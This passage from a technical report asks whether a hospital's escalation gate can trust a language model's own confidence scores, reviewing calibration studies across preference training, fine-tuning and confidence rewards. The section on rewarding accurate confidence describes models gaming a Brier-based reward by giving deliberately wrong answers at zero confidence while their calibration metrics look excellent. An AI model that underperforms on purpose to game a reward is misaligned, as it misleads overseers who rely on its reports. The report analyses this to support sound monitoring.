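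Plants also tend to have a safe state. The Swedish railways used two programs for signalling and turned the lights red whenever they disagreed. A hospital has no equivalent safe state, because a patient whose prescription waits for a pharmacist may miss a dose. Needless escalation therefore matters more in a hospital than in a plant that rarely needs to shut down.

Finally, a plant loses little by ignoring its controller's self-assessment, but a language model may contain information about its own correctness that no outside predictor can recover. A gate that ignores this information could let through errors that the model's own score would have caught. Safety engineering has no ready answer to this problem because it does not arise with pressure controllers.

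The case for an independent gate therefore needs premises about AI systems in particular. It can be stated in four:

1. Training inflates a model's own confidence, so a gate that reads it lets through wrong answers it should stop.
2. Later training moves that confidence without warning, so a threshold that worked for one version may not work for the next.
3. An outside predictor gives up little information, because the model has little private knowledge about its correctness or the predictor can make up for what it lacks.
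4. Operators can build such a predictor, keep it current and make it fail on different cases.

If all four hold, a high-stakes gate should use an independent predictor, or at least not rely on the model's own confidence alone. The weaker conclusion is closer to the engineering principle, which rules out only relying on a function alone to detect its own failure.

A general suspicion of self-assessment cannot support Premise 1. When Knight and Leveson asked their programmers to estimate the reliability of their own programs, at least 15 of the 21 who answered underestimated it. The premise also has to concern more than inflated confidence scores, because recalibration can correct those without a second system. The argument is much stronger if training also makes wrong answers harder to tell from right ones.

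The strength of premise 2 depends on who controls the model. It is weak if the operator keeps the model fixed and tests each new version before use, but much stronger if a supplier can change the model overnight. If premise 3 is false, that would favour a gate that uses both sources, since neither would contain all the useful information. The 1986 experiment casts the most doubt on premise 4, which the argument needs. An operator who replaces the model's own confidence with a predictor that is out of date, or that misses the same wrong answers, is no safer despite paying for a second system.

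## Does preference training make a model's own confidence too high?

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict the next word fragment across a very large body of text, which produces a base model. They then turn the base model into an assistant through post-training. This usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference training, which moves it towards responses that people prefer. According to premise 1, preference training inflates the model's confidence and so lets wrong answers through the gate.

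The worry goes back to two early reports. Kadavath and colleagues (2022) found that large base models give well-calibrated probabilities with a simple rescaling, but looked only briefly at preference-trained models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) suggested that preference training can worsen the calibration of a model's probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) built on these reports by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 2 70B, an open model, and found that the chat version's probabilities were generally less well calibrated.

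Preference training could make a model's confidence too high even if no one prefers confident language. Suppose a model cannot tell certain questions apart, and on these questions answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%. If the model puts probability q on A, its average pre-training score is 0.7 ln q + 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is highest at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer yields an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q), which is highest at q = 1. The model then learns to answer A every time, and its probability no longer reflects that A is wrong 30% of the time.

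That argument concerns token probabilities. For verbalised confidence, researchers have proposed a different mechanism, in which the reward itself favours confident statements.

### How a taste for confidence could reach the model

Preference training often uses a reward model, a second network that gives each response a score. Its training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, one that people chose and one that they rejected. Training minimises

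−ln σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)),

where R is the score and σ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the chosen response pulls ahead. Correctness does not appear in the formula, so if the chosen responses in the data tend to sound surer, the reward model can reduce its loss by scoring sureness. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then adjusts the language model until its responses score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on the pairs without a separate reward model, and the model it produces can itself serve as one.

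Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the first step directly in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a standard test set for reward models, and added random confidence scores, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two copies of a response differed only in confidence score, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence copy higher, whether people had originally chosen or rejected that response. When the response people had rejected was given high confidence and the one they had chosen was given low confidence, the models rated the rejected response higher far more often than they did without confidence scores.

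It is reasonable for a reward model to favor high confidence on a good response, so the evidence of bias comes from the rejected responses. People may have rejected some of those for their tone or length rather than for an error. Leng and colleagues also point out that reward models rarely see explicit confidence scores in training, so the test may partly measure how they handle unfamiliar text. Still, a reward model that scores a rejected response higher when it includes "confidence: 9" is poorly suited to training a model to state calibrated confidence.

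The DPO formula for implicit reward, β ln(π/π₀), shows how a bias in the reward changes the model. π is the trained model's probability for a response, π₀ is the probability before training, and β controls how far the model may move. If two versions of an answer differ only in their stated confidence, and the reward is higher by Δ for the more confident one, training multiplies the odds of that version relative to the other by e^(Δ/β).

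Suppose this factor is 8, and the model originally stated high confidence on 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. Afterwards, it states high confidence on 97% of the right answers and 84% of the wrong ones. With only two levels of confidence, AUROC drops from 0.70 to 0.56. The bias is the same for right and wrong answers, but the stated scores discriminate less because nearly all of them are now high. The model's underlying probability of stating high confidence is still higher for right answers (97%) than for wrong ones (84%), so an operator who could read that probability would have a more useful score than the stated one.

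Leng and colleagues compared two preference-trained models, one trained with PPO and the other with DPO, with their versions from before that training. They asked each version to rate its confidence in its answers to CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, from 0 to 10. The earlier versions spread their ratings over more of the scale, while the preference-trained versions gave mostly high ratings.

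The calibration results from Leng and colleagues' own PPO training are less clear. They conclude that PPO raised ECE. For Mistral-7B it mostly did, though by less than 0.02 when the model answered directly. But for Llama3-8B, ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons, and accuracy rose in all nine. When Llama3-8B answered CommonsenseQA directly, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE, which gives about 93% before PPO and 94% after, so nearly all of the overconfidence was present before PPO.

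Llama3-8B's stated confidence was already poor at separating correct answers from incorrect ones before PPO. Across the same 12 comparisons, its AUROC started between 0.51 and 0.65, and PPO raised it in six and lowered it in the other six.

This ordinary PPO run included no prompts requesting a confidence score, so the reward model's bias could affect confidence only indirectly. In another run, Leng and colleagues requested a score in a quarter of the single-turn prompts and kept the same reward model. Llama3-8B's ECE was higher than under ordinary PPO in 9 of 12 comparisons, and its AUROC was lower in 9 of 12. On directly answered CommonsenseQA questions, ECE rose from 0.173 to 0.222 and AUROC fell from 0.58 to 0.51, although accuracy rose slightly. A further run used the same kind of prompts with a reward model corrected for the bias, and its ECE was 0.121. Comparing these last two runs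 gives the best evidence for the mechanism, because the reward differs while the rest of the training is much the same. The results also narrow the claim, because the bias harmed the confidence scores mostly when the model was rewarded for stating its confidence.

### From base model to assistant

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a broader comparison of six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The researchers tested each as a base model and after instruction tuning, their term for all post-training, using four-option questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects.

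Assistants normally receive text in a chat format that marks which parts come from the user and which from the model. Earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format, so the format might have caused the poor calibration. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also ran the instruction-tuned models on the plain prompt they gave the base models.

The first measure of confidence was the probability the model gave to each option's letter. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. The chat format added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 2.7 points of ECE. Most of the increase in ECE therefore came from the tuning, but its size varied widely between models. On the plain prompt, ECE rose by about 2 points for Llama 3.1 70B and by 32 for Gemma 3 4B. In the chat format, Gemma 3 4B was right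 58% of the time with an ECE of 0.42, roughly what it would get by giving every answer it chose a probability of 1.

They then asked for confidence explicitly, with P(True), a stated percentage, or a phrase from "very low" to "very high". They placed each of the four options in the conversation in turn, instead of letting the model choose an answer, and asked the model how confident it was that the option was correct. Three of every four answers it judged were therefore wrong. The table gives the average ECE.

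| Model and prompt | P(True) | Stated percentage | Stated phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain prompt | 0.096 | 0.393 | 0.340 |
| Instruction-tuned, plain prompt | 0.272 | 0.549 | 0.453 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format, answer shown as the model's own | 0.288 | 0.608 | 0.501 |
| Instruction-tuned, chat format, answer shown as the user's | 0.190 | 0.429 | 0.240 |

Instruction tuning made all three scores worse. But the base models' stated percentages already had an ECE of 0.393, so preference training cannot be the only reason that verbalised confidence is unreliable.

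### The same answer, shown as the model's or the user's

The last two rows of the table differ in who appears to have given the answer. Average confidence in an option was higher when it appeared in the model's part of the conversation than in the user's, by 16 points for P(True), 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this ownership bias. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, since only one can be right. The total averaged between 198% and 315%, depending on the method, when the options appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's.

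Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model behaves as though it would have given a different answer if it had not been confident in this one. This inference has some merit in ordinary use, because an answer the model chose is more likely to be right than an option picked at random, but it has none in the experiment, where the researchers supplied the answer. The experiment may therefore overestimate how much unjustified confidence a model has in answers it chose itself.

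They also contrast the result with sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with their users, which should have pushed confidence the other way. However, the user in this experiment never claims to believe the answer. The prompt only presents a question "with answer" and asks about "the answer", while the other version asks about "your answer". The model might well react differently to a user who insisted on a wrong dose.

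The effect also appeared outside multiple choice. The average gap in confidence was between 10 and 20 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and between 8 and 11 points on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. For GPT-5.2, a closed model and the newest in any of these experiments, the gap on MMLU was 8 points for P(True), 11 for percentages and 22 for phrases. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues give only these differences for GPT-5.2, so an operator cannot tell from them how well calibrated the model is in either format.

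An operator can use the finding without retraining the model by copying its answer into a new prompt as the user's text and asking for a confidence score there. This lowered average ECE from 0.288 to 0.190 for P(True) and from 0.501 to 0.240 for phrases, which is better than the base models' 0.340. It requires one more call to the model.

These gains come partly from lowering scores that were far too high. A constant score of 25% for every option would be useless, but it would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875. Even when the answers were shown as the user's, P(True) and stated percentages did worse than this constant guess, with average Brier scores of 0.208 and 0.352, and phrases did barely better, at 0.181. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues do not report AUROC. They do note that confidence in some wrong answers was near zero when they were shown as the user's but as high as 60%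 when they were shown as the model's own, which suggests that the new prompt may also improve how well the scores rank correct answers above wrong ones. A hospital could find out by scoring the same checked answers both ways and comparing the AUROCs.

### Is preference training the cause?

Comparing base models with instruction-tuned models doesn't isolate the effect of preference training, because the tuned models have also had supervised fine-tuning and sometimes other reinforcement learning. This applies to the comparison of Llama 2 70B with its chat version. The evidence linking the own-answer effect to preference training is even weaker, because base models have no chat format in which to test it. Learning to imitate an assistant during supervised fine-tuning might be enough to produce the effect.

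Researchers disagree about what the earlier evidence shows. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and colleagues as finding that instruction tuning drives miscalibration. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, cites the same study as showing that instruction tuning and preference training can preserve or even improve good calibration. Chhikara also compared nine models and concluded that preference training alone does not guarantee better calibration. For example, Qwen-QwQ-32B, which he lists as having had no preference training, was better calibrated than two preference-trained Llama models when choosing from a list of options. But the Qwen model has about four times as many parameters as either Llama model and was trained on different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of preference training.

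Following one model through every stage of its training is a better test. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) does this for openly documented Mistral and LLaMA models, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO to reinforcement learning on verifiable answers. The models' probabilities became sharper at every stage, starting with supervised fine-tuning. The last two stages increased one class of confident errors by a factor of up to 13.7. This count can grow just because more of a model's answers are confident, so it does not show that the ranking got worse. But the result suggests that preference training is one of several contributors to overconfidence.

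Reinforcement learning on verifiable answers is the most useful of these stages for testing the causal claim, because its reward doesn't depend on human preferences. A program checks the final answer to a mathematics problem, or runs the code the model wrote, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. In *GRPO*, a common version, the model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely.

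*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that overconfidence is built into such a reward. For a given problem, the expected reward is the total probability that the model puts on all responses ending in a right answer, so the model gains nothing by keeping some probability on alternatives when it is unsure. The expected reward is highest when wrong answers have no probability, and nothing in the reward stops training before that point. The paper slightly overstates this by saying that the best solution puts all probability on a single response, since spreading it over several correct responses gives the same expected reward.

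Certainty on the training problems would do no harm if the answers were right, but it can be misplaced on new ones. A small change in a problem's wording or numbers can change the correct answer, yet it changes the model's probabilities only slightly, so they stay close to 1. The model then gives a wrong answer with nearly the same confidence.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked it on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but after training the model answered about 42% of the 2024 problems correctly. Over five sets of mathematics problems, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248 because accuracy rose from 49% to 60%. Since accuracy gains can hide overconfidence, the researchers also measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy in only those bins where confidence was higher. That gap rose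 from 0.312 to 0.362.

So a model can become overconfident without any bias in human judgements or reward models. Leng and colleagues found evidence for the preference mechanism in their experiments, but removing it would leave the general incentive to concentrate probability on the answer with the highest reward. The cause matters less to an operator deciding whether to trust a score than to a developer who hopes to fix the problem by correcting the reward model.

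### Why studies disagree about stated confidence

Tian and colleagues reported more favourable results for verbalised confidence. In ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat, it was usually better calibrated than the models' probabilities, often halving ECE. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, asking ChatGPT for an answer and a probability together gave an ECE of 0.068, compared with 0.140 from its answer probabilities and 0.164 from P(True). In the 2026 experiments, by contrast, P(True) was better calibrated than a stated percentage, with an ECE of 0.288 against 0.608.

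Much of the conflict comes from differences in which answers the model had to judge. Tian and colleagues scored only the answer the model gave to an open question. If a model assigns 90% confidence to every answer and is right on 80% of trivia questions, its ECE is 0.10. If the same model has to rate all four options of each multiple-choice question, its ECE is 0.65, because only a quarter of the options are right. The first test is closer to what a gate does, which is to score the answer the model proposes to send.

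The studies also obtained their probabilities differently. Closed models often don't expose token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues asked each question ten times and used the share of matching answers, which this report calls agreement between samples. They also estimated P(True) from repeated replies, whereas Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues read it directly from the model and could detect much smaller differences.

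Calibration was also worse when Tian and colleagues let ChatGPT answer first and asked for its confidence in a second turn, the method used in the 2026 experiments. ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.068 to 0.131. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the stated score had an ECE of 0.340, worse than the 0.312 for P(True). Asking for four guesses and a probability for each in a single reply worked much better, with ECEs of 0.054 on TriviaQA and 0.065 on SciQ. The advantage of stated confidence was much less consistent for Llama 2 than for the closed models.

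ChatGPT's stated confidence was better calibrated than its answer probabilities, but it was not always better for choosing which questions to answer. Tian and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, where higher is better. Stated confidence scored 0.879 on TriviaQA and 0.744 on SciQ, while answer probabilities scored 0.869 and 0.752. An operator with enough labelled cases to recalibrate either score would have had little reason to prefer one on these two datasets. On TruthfulQA, stated confidence scored clearly higher, at 0.545 against 0.418.

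### How much remapping repairs

Recalibration doesn't change the ranking of the scores, so it can undo the harm only if training left that ranking intact. In tests by Tian and colleagues, temperature scaling, which adjusts all scores with a single fitted number, cut the ECE of ChatGPT's stated confidence on SciQ from 0.234 to 0.084. On TruthfulQA, it left the ECE of P(True) at 0.47, though a more flexible curve might have reduced that error.

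The case against using a model's own confidence therefore depends heavily on whether training damages the ranking, and the evidence is mixed. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, reinforcement learning lowered the AUROC of token probabilities on mathematics from 0.796 to 0.749, which leaves a usable signal. The AUROC of stated confidence fell on all five sets of problems, from 0.609 to 0.532 overall, which is close to chance. Overconfidence in the stated scores also fell, from 0.426 to 0.363, so an operator tracking only overconfidence would have seen an improvement while the scores became almost useless for deciding when to abstain. On three sets of programming problems, both AUROC and overconfidence rose with training.

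The saturation in the DPO example above would explain why stated confidence degrades more than token probabilities do. Once a model writes "95%" after almost every answer, that number is little help in ranking the answers, although their token probabilities may still differ. None of these experiments tests this explanation directly. If it is right, a hospital that runs an open model should read P(True) or token probabilities from the model instead of asking it for a percentage, though a hospital that uses a closed model may not have that option.

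Ma and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning distorts a model's internal representations so badly that later corrections are ineffective. They trained a small classifier on statistics of the generated tokens, and it reached an AUROC of only 0.575 on mathematics. But the plain token probabilities of the same model had an AUROC of 0.749, so the classifier failed to use information that was still there. Its low score is therefore weak evidence that a better classifier would also fail.

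Even if confidence still ranks answers well, a correction fitted on one kind of question may fail on another. Chhikara found that GPT-4o had an expected calibration error of 0.071 on TriviaQA, where it was right 90% of the time, and 0.450 on SimpleQA, a set of deliberately hard factual questions, where it was right 35% of the time. If nearly all of the SimpleQA error is overconfidence, the model's average confidence there was about 80%. Giving the model four options, including the right answer, reduced the SimpleQA error to 0.037, but it also doubled accuracy, and a hospital would already need to know the right answer to be sure of including it.

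A curve fitted on routine renewals would therefore lower GPT-4o's scores only a little, and its score for a patient with an unusual combination of medicines would still be far too high. The hospital would need checked outcomes from unusual cases, and it has the fewest of those.

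## How fine-tuning changes a model's confidence, and whether training can repair it

Even a hospital with plenty of checked outcomes has validated only one version of its model. The developer may later release an update, or the hospital may fine-tune the model on its own examples so that it writes discharge letters in the house style. Nobody intends these changes to affect how the model scores its dose calculations, but they may, because the score the gate uses comes from the same weights.

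Suppose that in March, 700 of every 1,000 dose answers score above the threshold of 0.95, and 7 of those are wrong. After the fine-tuning, the model gives the same answers with slightly higher token probabilities. Now 850 answers pass, and 34 of them are wrong. The extra 150 answers contain 27 errors, a rate of 18%. Using the earlier losses of 100 for a wrong dose and 5 for a check, sending one of these extra answers has an average loss of 18, compared with 5 for checking it.

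If the scores are still in the same order, the hospital can raise the threshold until the same 700 answers pass. If the order has changed, there may be no threshold that restores the old performance. Premise 2 is therefore a separate problem from the inflation that preference training can cause. An operator can correct a constant bias once, but has to find and correct a shifting bias after every change.

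### The same scores before and after fine-tuning

In *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026), researchers tested whether the order survives supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six open models, ranging from the small, old BART Base and Flan-T5 Base to Qwen 2.5 14B, on each of three tasks: English-to-Afrikaans translation, questions about a passage (SQuAD) and school mathematics (GSM8K). They computed twelve confidence scores for every model and task, which makes 216 configurations. Some scores came from token probabilities, some from agreement between outputs sampled with parts of the network randomly switched off, and some from both. The results do not cover confidence that a model states in its output, such as a written percentage.

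A translation can be partly right, so the researchers needed a measure that allows for degrees of quality. They used the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). It starts with all the outputs, rejects them one at a time from the lowest confidence upwards, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. Then

PRR = (area for the score − area for random rejection) / (area for perfect rejection − area for random rejection),

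where each area lies under a curve of average quality against the share rejected, and perfect rejection removes the worst outputs first. A PRR of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative value is worse than chance.

The five answers used earlier to explain AURC were, from the highest score to the lowest, right, right, wrong, right and wrong. As the lowest-scored answers are rejected one at a time, the share of right answers among those remaining goes from 0.6 to 0.75, 0.67, 1 and 1, which averages 0.80. Perfect rejection would average 0.87 and random rejection 0.60, so the PRR is about 0.75. The paper calls this calibration, but PRR measures discrimination because it depends only on the order of the scores, and recalibration cannot restore lost discrimination.

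After fine-tuning, PRR fell in 112 of the 216 configurations (significantly in 43) and rose in 104 (significantly in 47). Over ten epochs, or complete passes through the training data, PRR dropped by as much as 0.290 from one epoch to the next, and the best score for a given model could change. The number of training examples made a significant difference in 31 configurations. The researchers conclude that nobody can tell from the original model whether fine-tuning will improve or damage its scores.

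The nearly even split overstates how random the changes were. In the paper, average token probability and average token entropy change by similar amounts in opposite directions. For BART on SQuAD, the PRR of token probability rose by 0.626 and that of token entropy fell by 0.638, while on mathematics the changes were −0.467 and +0.467. High entropy means that the model spread its probability over many possible words, so the sign of entropy must be reversed before it is used as a confidence score. The paper does not appear to reverse it. If so, one real improvement would count as both an improvement and a decline, which would push the totals towards an even split whatever fine-tuning did.

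The pattern is clearer for token probability alone. Its PRR improved in 13 of the 18 combinations of model and task, including all six on SQuAD, and got worse in five, four of them on mathematics. But an operator still could not have guessed the result for a particular model. On mathematics, the score's PRR fell by 0.292 for Gemma 2 2B but rose by 0.129 for the larger Gemma 2 9B.

Part of the change also comes from learning the task for the first time, since a model that has never seen the task may not yet produce the right kind of output. With the model after one epoch as the baseline, 110 configurations got worse, but only two significantly. The danger for a hospital is therefore greatest when it moves a gate from a general model to a fine-tuned one, and probably smaller when it extends a training run it has already tested.

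The researchers then used the scores to pick out right answers on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, which is close to how a gate would use them. AUROC fell in 35 of 72 cases. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the AUROC of token probability dropped from 0.687 to 0.553, which is so close to chance (0.5) that a threshold would be of little use. With Flan-T5, it rose from 0.545 to 0.610. The problem with entropy also affects this count. Token entropy in the Qwen model appears to improve from 0.317 to 0.461, but with the sign reversed it falls from 0.683 to 0.539.

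Fine-tuning disturbs the order because it raises token probabilities for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers. In most of the models, the probabilities rose with each epoch, whether or not the answers improved. For Llama 3.1 8B on SQuAD, 51% of the answers became more probable and worse between the first epoch and the end of training, while only 12% became less probable and better. One model was asked whether lightning ever strikes twice in the same place. It correctly answered yes with a score of 0.39 before fine-tuning, and incorrectly answered no with a score of 0.70 afterwards.

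The probability a model assigns to an answer partly reflects how closely the answer resembles the training examples. This link was small but significant on SQuAD and GSM8K. A model trained on discharge letters might therefore assign a higher probability to any dose that appears in a typical discharge-letter sentence. A score based on agreement between samples tended to err in the other direction, dropping for some answers that had improved. An operator who learns how one of these scores drifts therefore cannot assume that another drifts the same way.

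### Stated confidence after unrelated training

There is less evidence on stated confidence. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-4B facts about 200 fictional authors, then tested it on TruthfulQA, an unrelated benchmark. They asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer and compared the Brier score with the original model's. Ordinary fine-tuning worsened the score by 14.7 points on a 100-point scale from perfect to worst possible.

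That increase doesn't necessarily mean the model became worse at judging its answers, because its accuracy on TruthfulQA also fell by 13.9 points. If the model had given every answer 90% confidence both before and after, each point of lost accuracy would have added 0.8 points to the Brier score, since a wrong answer at 90% scores 0.81 and a right one scores 0.01. Lost accuracy would then account for about 11 of the 14.7 points.

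The better evidence comes from FINCH, Prashant and colleagues' proposed method for stopping models from forgetting what they knew. The learning rate is a setting that affects how much each training step changes the model's weights. FINCH lowers it when the model is doing badly on the current examples, because their analysis links forgetting to large steps at those moments. The model learned the new facts just as well, and its TruthfulQA accuracy fell by only 2.6 points. But its Brier score still got worse by 9.1 points, and on the same assumption the lost accuracy would explain about 2 of them. The model's confidence had evidently changed, even though its answers were nearly as good as before.

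All nine training methods in that comparison made the Brier score worse. The score rose by 14.9 points with LoRA, a popular method that needs less computation because it trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. A hospital therefore cannot assume that such lightweight fine-tuning is harmless to the gate. The smallest increase was 1.9 points, from a method that taught the model hardly any of the new facts. However, the comparison covers only one small model and one kind of question, and without an AUROC we cannot tell how much of the damage recalibration could undo.

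Other research studies self-reports that aren't about confidence in a particular answer, such as how models describe themselves after fine-tuning has made their behaviour harmful. This evidence is at most suggestive about whether a model's confidence should decide when it abstains. A model could describe its general conduct accurately and still state 95% confidence in a wrong dose, or misdescribe its conduct and still give reliable confidence in the doses it recommends.

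### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer could reply that these scores, whether token probabilities or stated percentages, drift because they are by-products of training for something else, and that training for accurate confidence would fix this. If that works well enough, an operator would have little reason to build a second system.

A widely used method called RLCR does this with reinforcement learning. The model answers a question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1. A checker sets z to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, give the reward as

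z − (c − z)².

The z pays for a right answer, and the squared term is the Brier penalty. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected reward works out as

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero when c = p, so the model earns the highest expected reward by stating its true chance of being right. With p = 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 on average, while stating 0.95 earns about 0.43. When c = p, the expected reward is p², which always rises with accuracy, so the reward also favors better answers.

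This depends on how much weight correctness has. With a weight of a, the reward is a·z − (c − z)², and a model that reports honestly expects

a·p − p(1 − p).

The slope of this expression is a − 1 + 2p, so if a is below 1, the expected reward falls as p rises from zero to (1 − a)/2 and returns to zero only when p reaches 1 − a. Below that point, the model earns more by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence. With a = 0.5 and a 40% chance of being right, an honest attempt earns −0.04 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

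A reward for correctness can still favour wrong answers. At a confidence of 0.1 and a = 0.5, a right answer earns 0.5 − 0.81 = −0.31 and a wrong one earns −0.01, because the penalty for doubting a right answer outweighs the reward for giving it. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general result for any pair of rewards, one for right answers and one for wrong. If honest confidence is optimal, the model never gains by becoming less accurate as long as, at the lowest confidence, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

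They also trained models with safe and unsafe rewards to see whether the models would exploit the gap. The table shows Qwen 2.5 3B's accuracy on general-knowledge questions with source texts, some of which they had removed at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier score, a = 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and Brier score, a = 0.5 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
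| Brier score only, a = 0 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a = 0.5, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The formula predicts this difference, because p is below 1 − a on hard questions. The model sometimes wrote "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. Training may not produce the behavior that the formula shows would earn the most reward, and results varied a good deal between datasets. With the same reward, accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems and hardly changed on another.

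An operator could easily miss this kind of gaming because ECE and AUROC may both look excellent. A wrong answer given with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated and correctly ranked at the bottom. In *Scaling with Confidence* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), training Llama 3.2 3B with a reward based on the Brier score alone reduced its accuracy from 37.2% to 13.1%, while its ECE improved from 0.134 to 0.060 and its AUROC from 0.563 to 0.676. Adding the correctness reward gave 43.3% accuracy, an ECE of 0.072 and an AUROC of 0.799.

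Gaming of this kind would increase escalations, leaving the pharmacist to work through cases the model could have handled. It would not send wrong doses to the ward, because the gate would stop them. To notice the gaming, the hospital has to track accuracy and coverage along with the confidence measures.

A weight of 1 removes the incentive to game the reward, so gaming is not a lasting objection to training confidence. Developers can also choose among safe rewards, including one tested by Tan and colleagues that has the same formula as the Behavioral Alignment Score. It penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. Models trained with rewards of this type tended to be less overconfident, which suits a gate with a threshold near 1. But training with a safe reward can still go badly. On the harder mathematics set, the small Qwen model's accuracy on easy problems was 33% when trained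 with this reward and 53% when trained on correctness alone.

### Confidence values that the model rarely tries

Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that a model learns only from the responses it produces. If it almost never states 30% confidence, it will rarely learn that 30% would have earned a better reward. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and the scores clustered at a few high values even when the answers were wrong.

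Training's push towards any confidence value is provably proportional to how often the model already states that value. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some group of questions and can state either 0.95 or 0.30. The expected Brier penalty is about 0.63 for stating 0.95 and 0.21 for stating 0.30, so switching to 0.30 would reduce the penalty by about 0.42. If the model already states 0.30 half the time, the push towards it is about 0.106. If it states 0.30 once in a hundred answers, the push is about 0.004, which is about 25 times weaker, although the gain from switching is the same.

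When Qwen3-8B was trained with RLCR, ECE fell during training but AUROC did not rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few confidence values it used often until its average confidence was about right. It was still poor at lowering its confidence on harder problems. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on one set of mathematics problems than on another, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower. In the final tests, however, AUROC across eight sets of mathematics problems was higher after RLCR (0.824) than before any training (0.719).

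Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the share of the 50 that were right and its own score, which is 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. If 30 of the 50 are right, the share is 0.6, so a right response gets a target of 0.8 and a wrong one 0.3. Because 61% of the targets would otherwise be 0 or 1, the researchers pick equal numbers of responses for every target value. The model learns confidence from all the responses but learns reasoning only from the right ones, so that it isn't trained on faulty reasoning.

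When RLCR started from CalibSFT, its AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.824 to 0.863 and its ECE fell from 0.145 to 0.086, with slightly higher accuracy. The same held for all five reinforcement-learning methods in the comparison. This is good evidence that training can improve how well stated confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, as well as how closely it matches actual accuracy, at least on questions like those in the training set.

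### New subjects and long tasks

All the training in those experiments was on mathematics. On eight sets of general reasoning questions, RLCR with CalibSFT had an AUROC of 0.713 and an ECE of 0.182. These are better than the original model's 0.657 and 0.469, but much worse than the results on mathematics. CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning raised AUROC on mathematics but lowered it to 0.612 on the general questions.

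In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) studied this carry-over directly, including to medicine and law. They sampled several answers from GPT-4.1 mini to each training question, measured how often the answers agreed, and found how accurate the model was at each level of agreement. They then trained the model to state that accuracy as its confidence. The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and trivia. On new questions of those kinds, the gains were large. For mathematics, AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.77 and ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.06. The table shows the results for subjects not covered in training.

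| Test | AUROC before | AUROC after | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine (MetaMedQA) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (LegalBench) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The training improved AUROC modestly in every case, but it made calibration worse on TruthfulQA. If a hospital had set its confidence threshold using the old model's scores and then adopted the retrained model without testing it again, it could have accepted more wrong answers than before.

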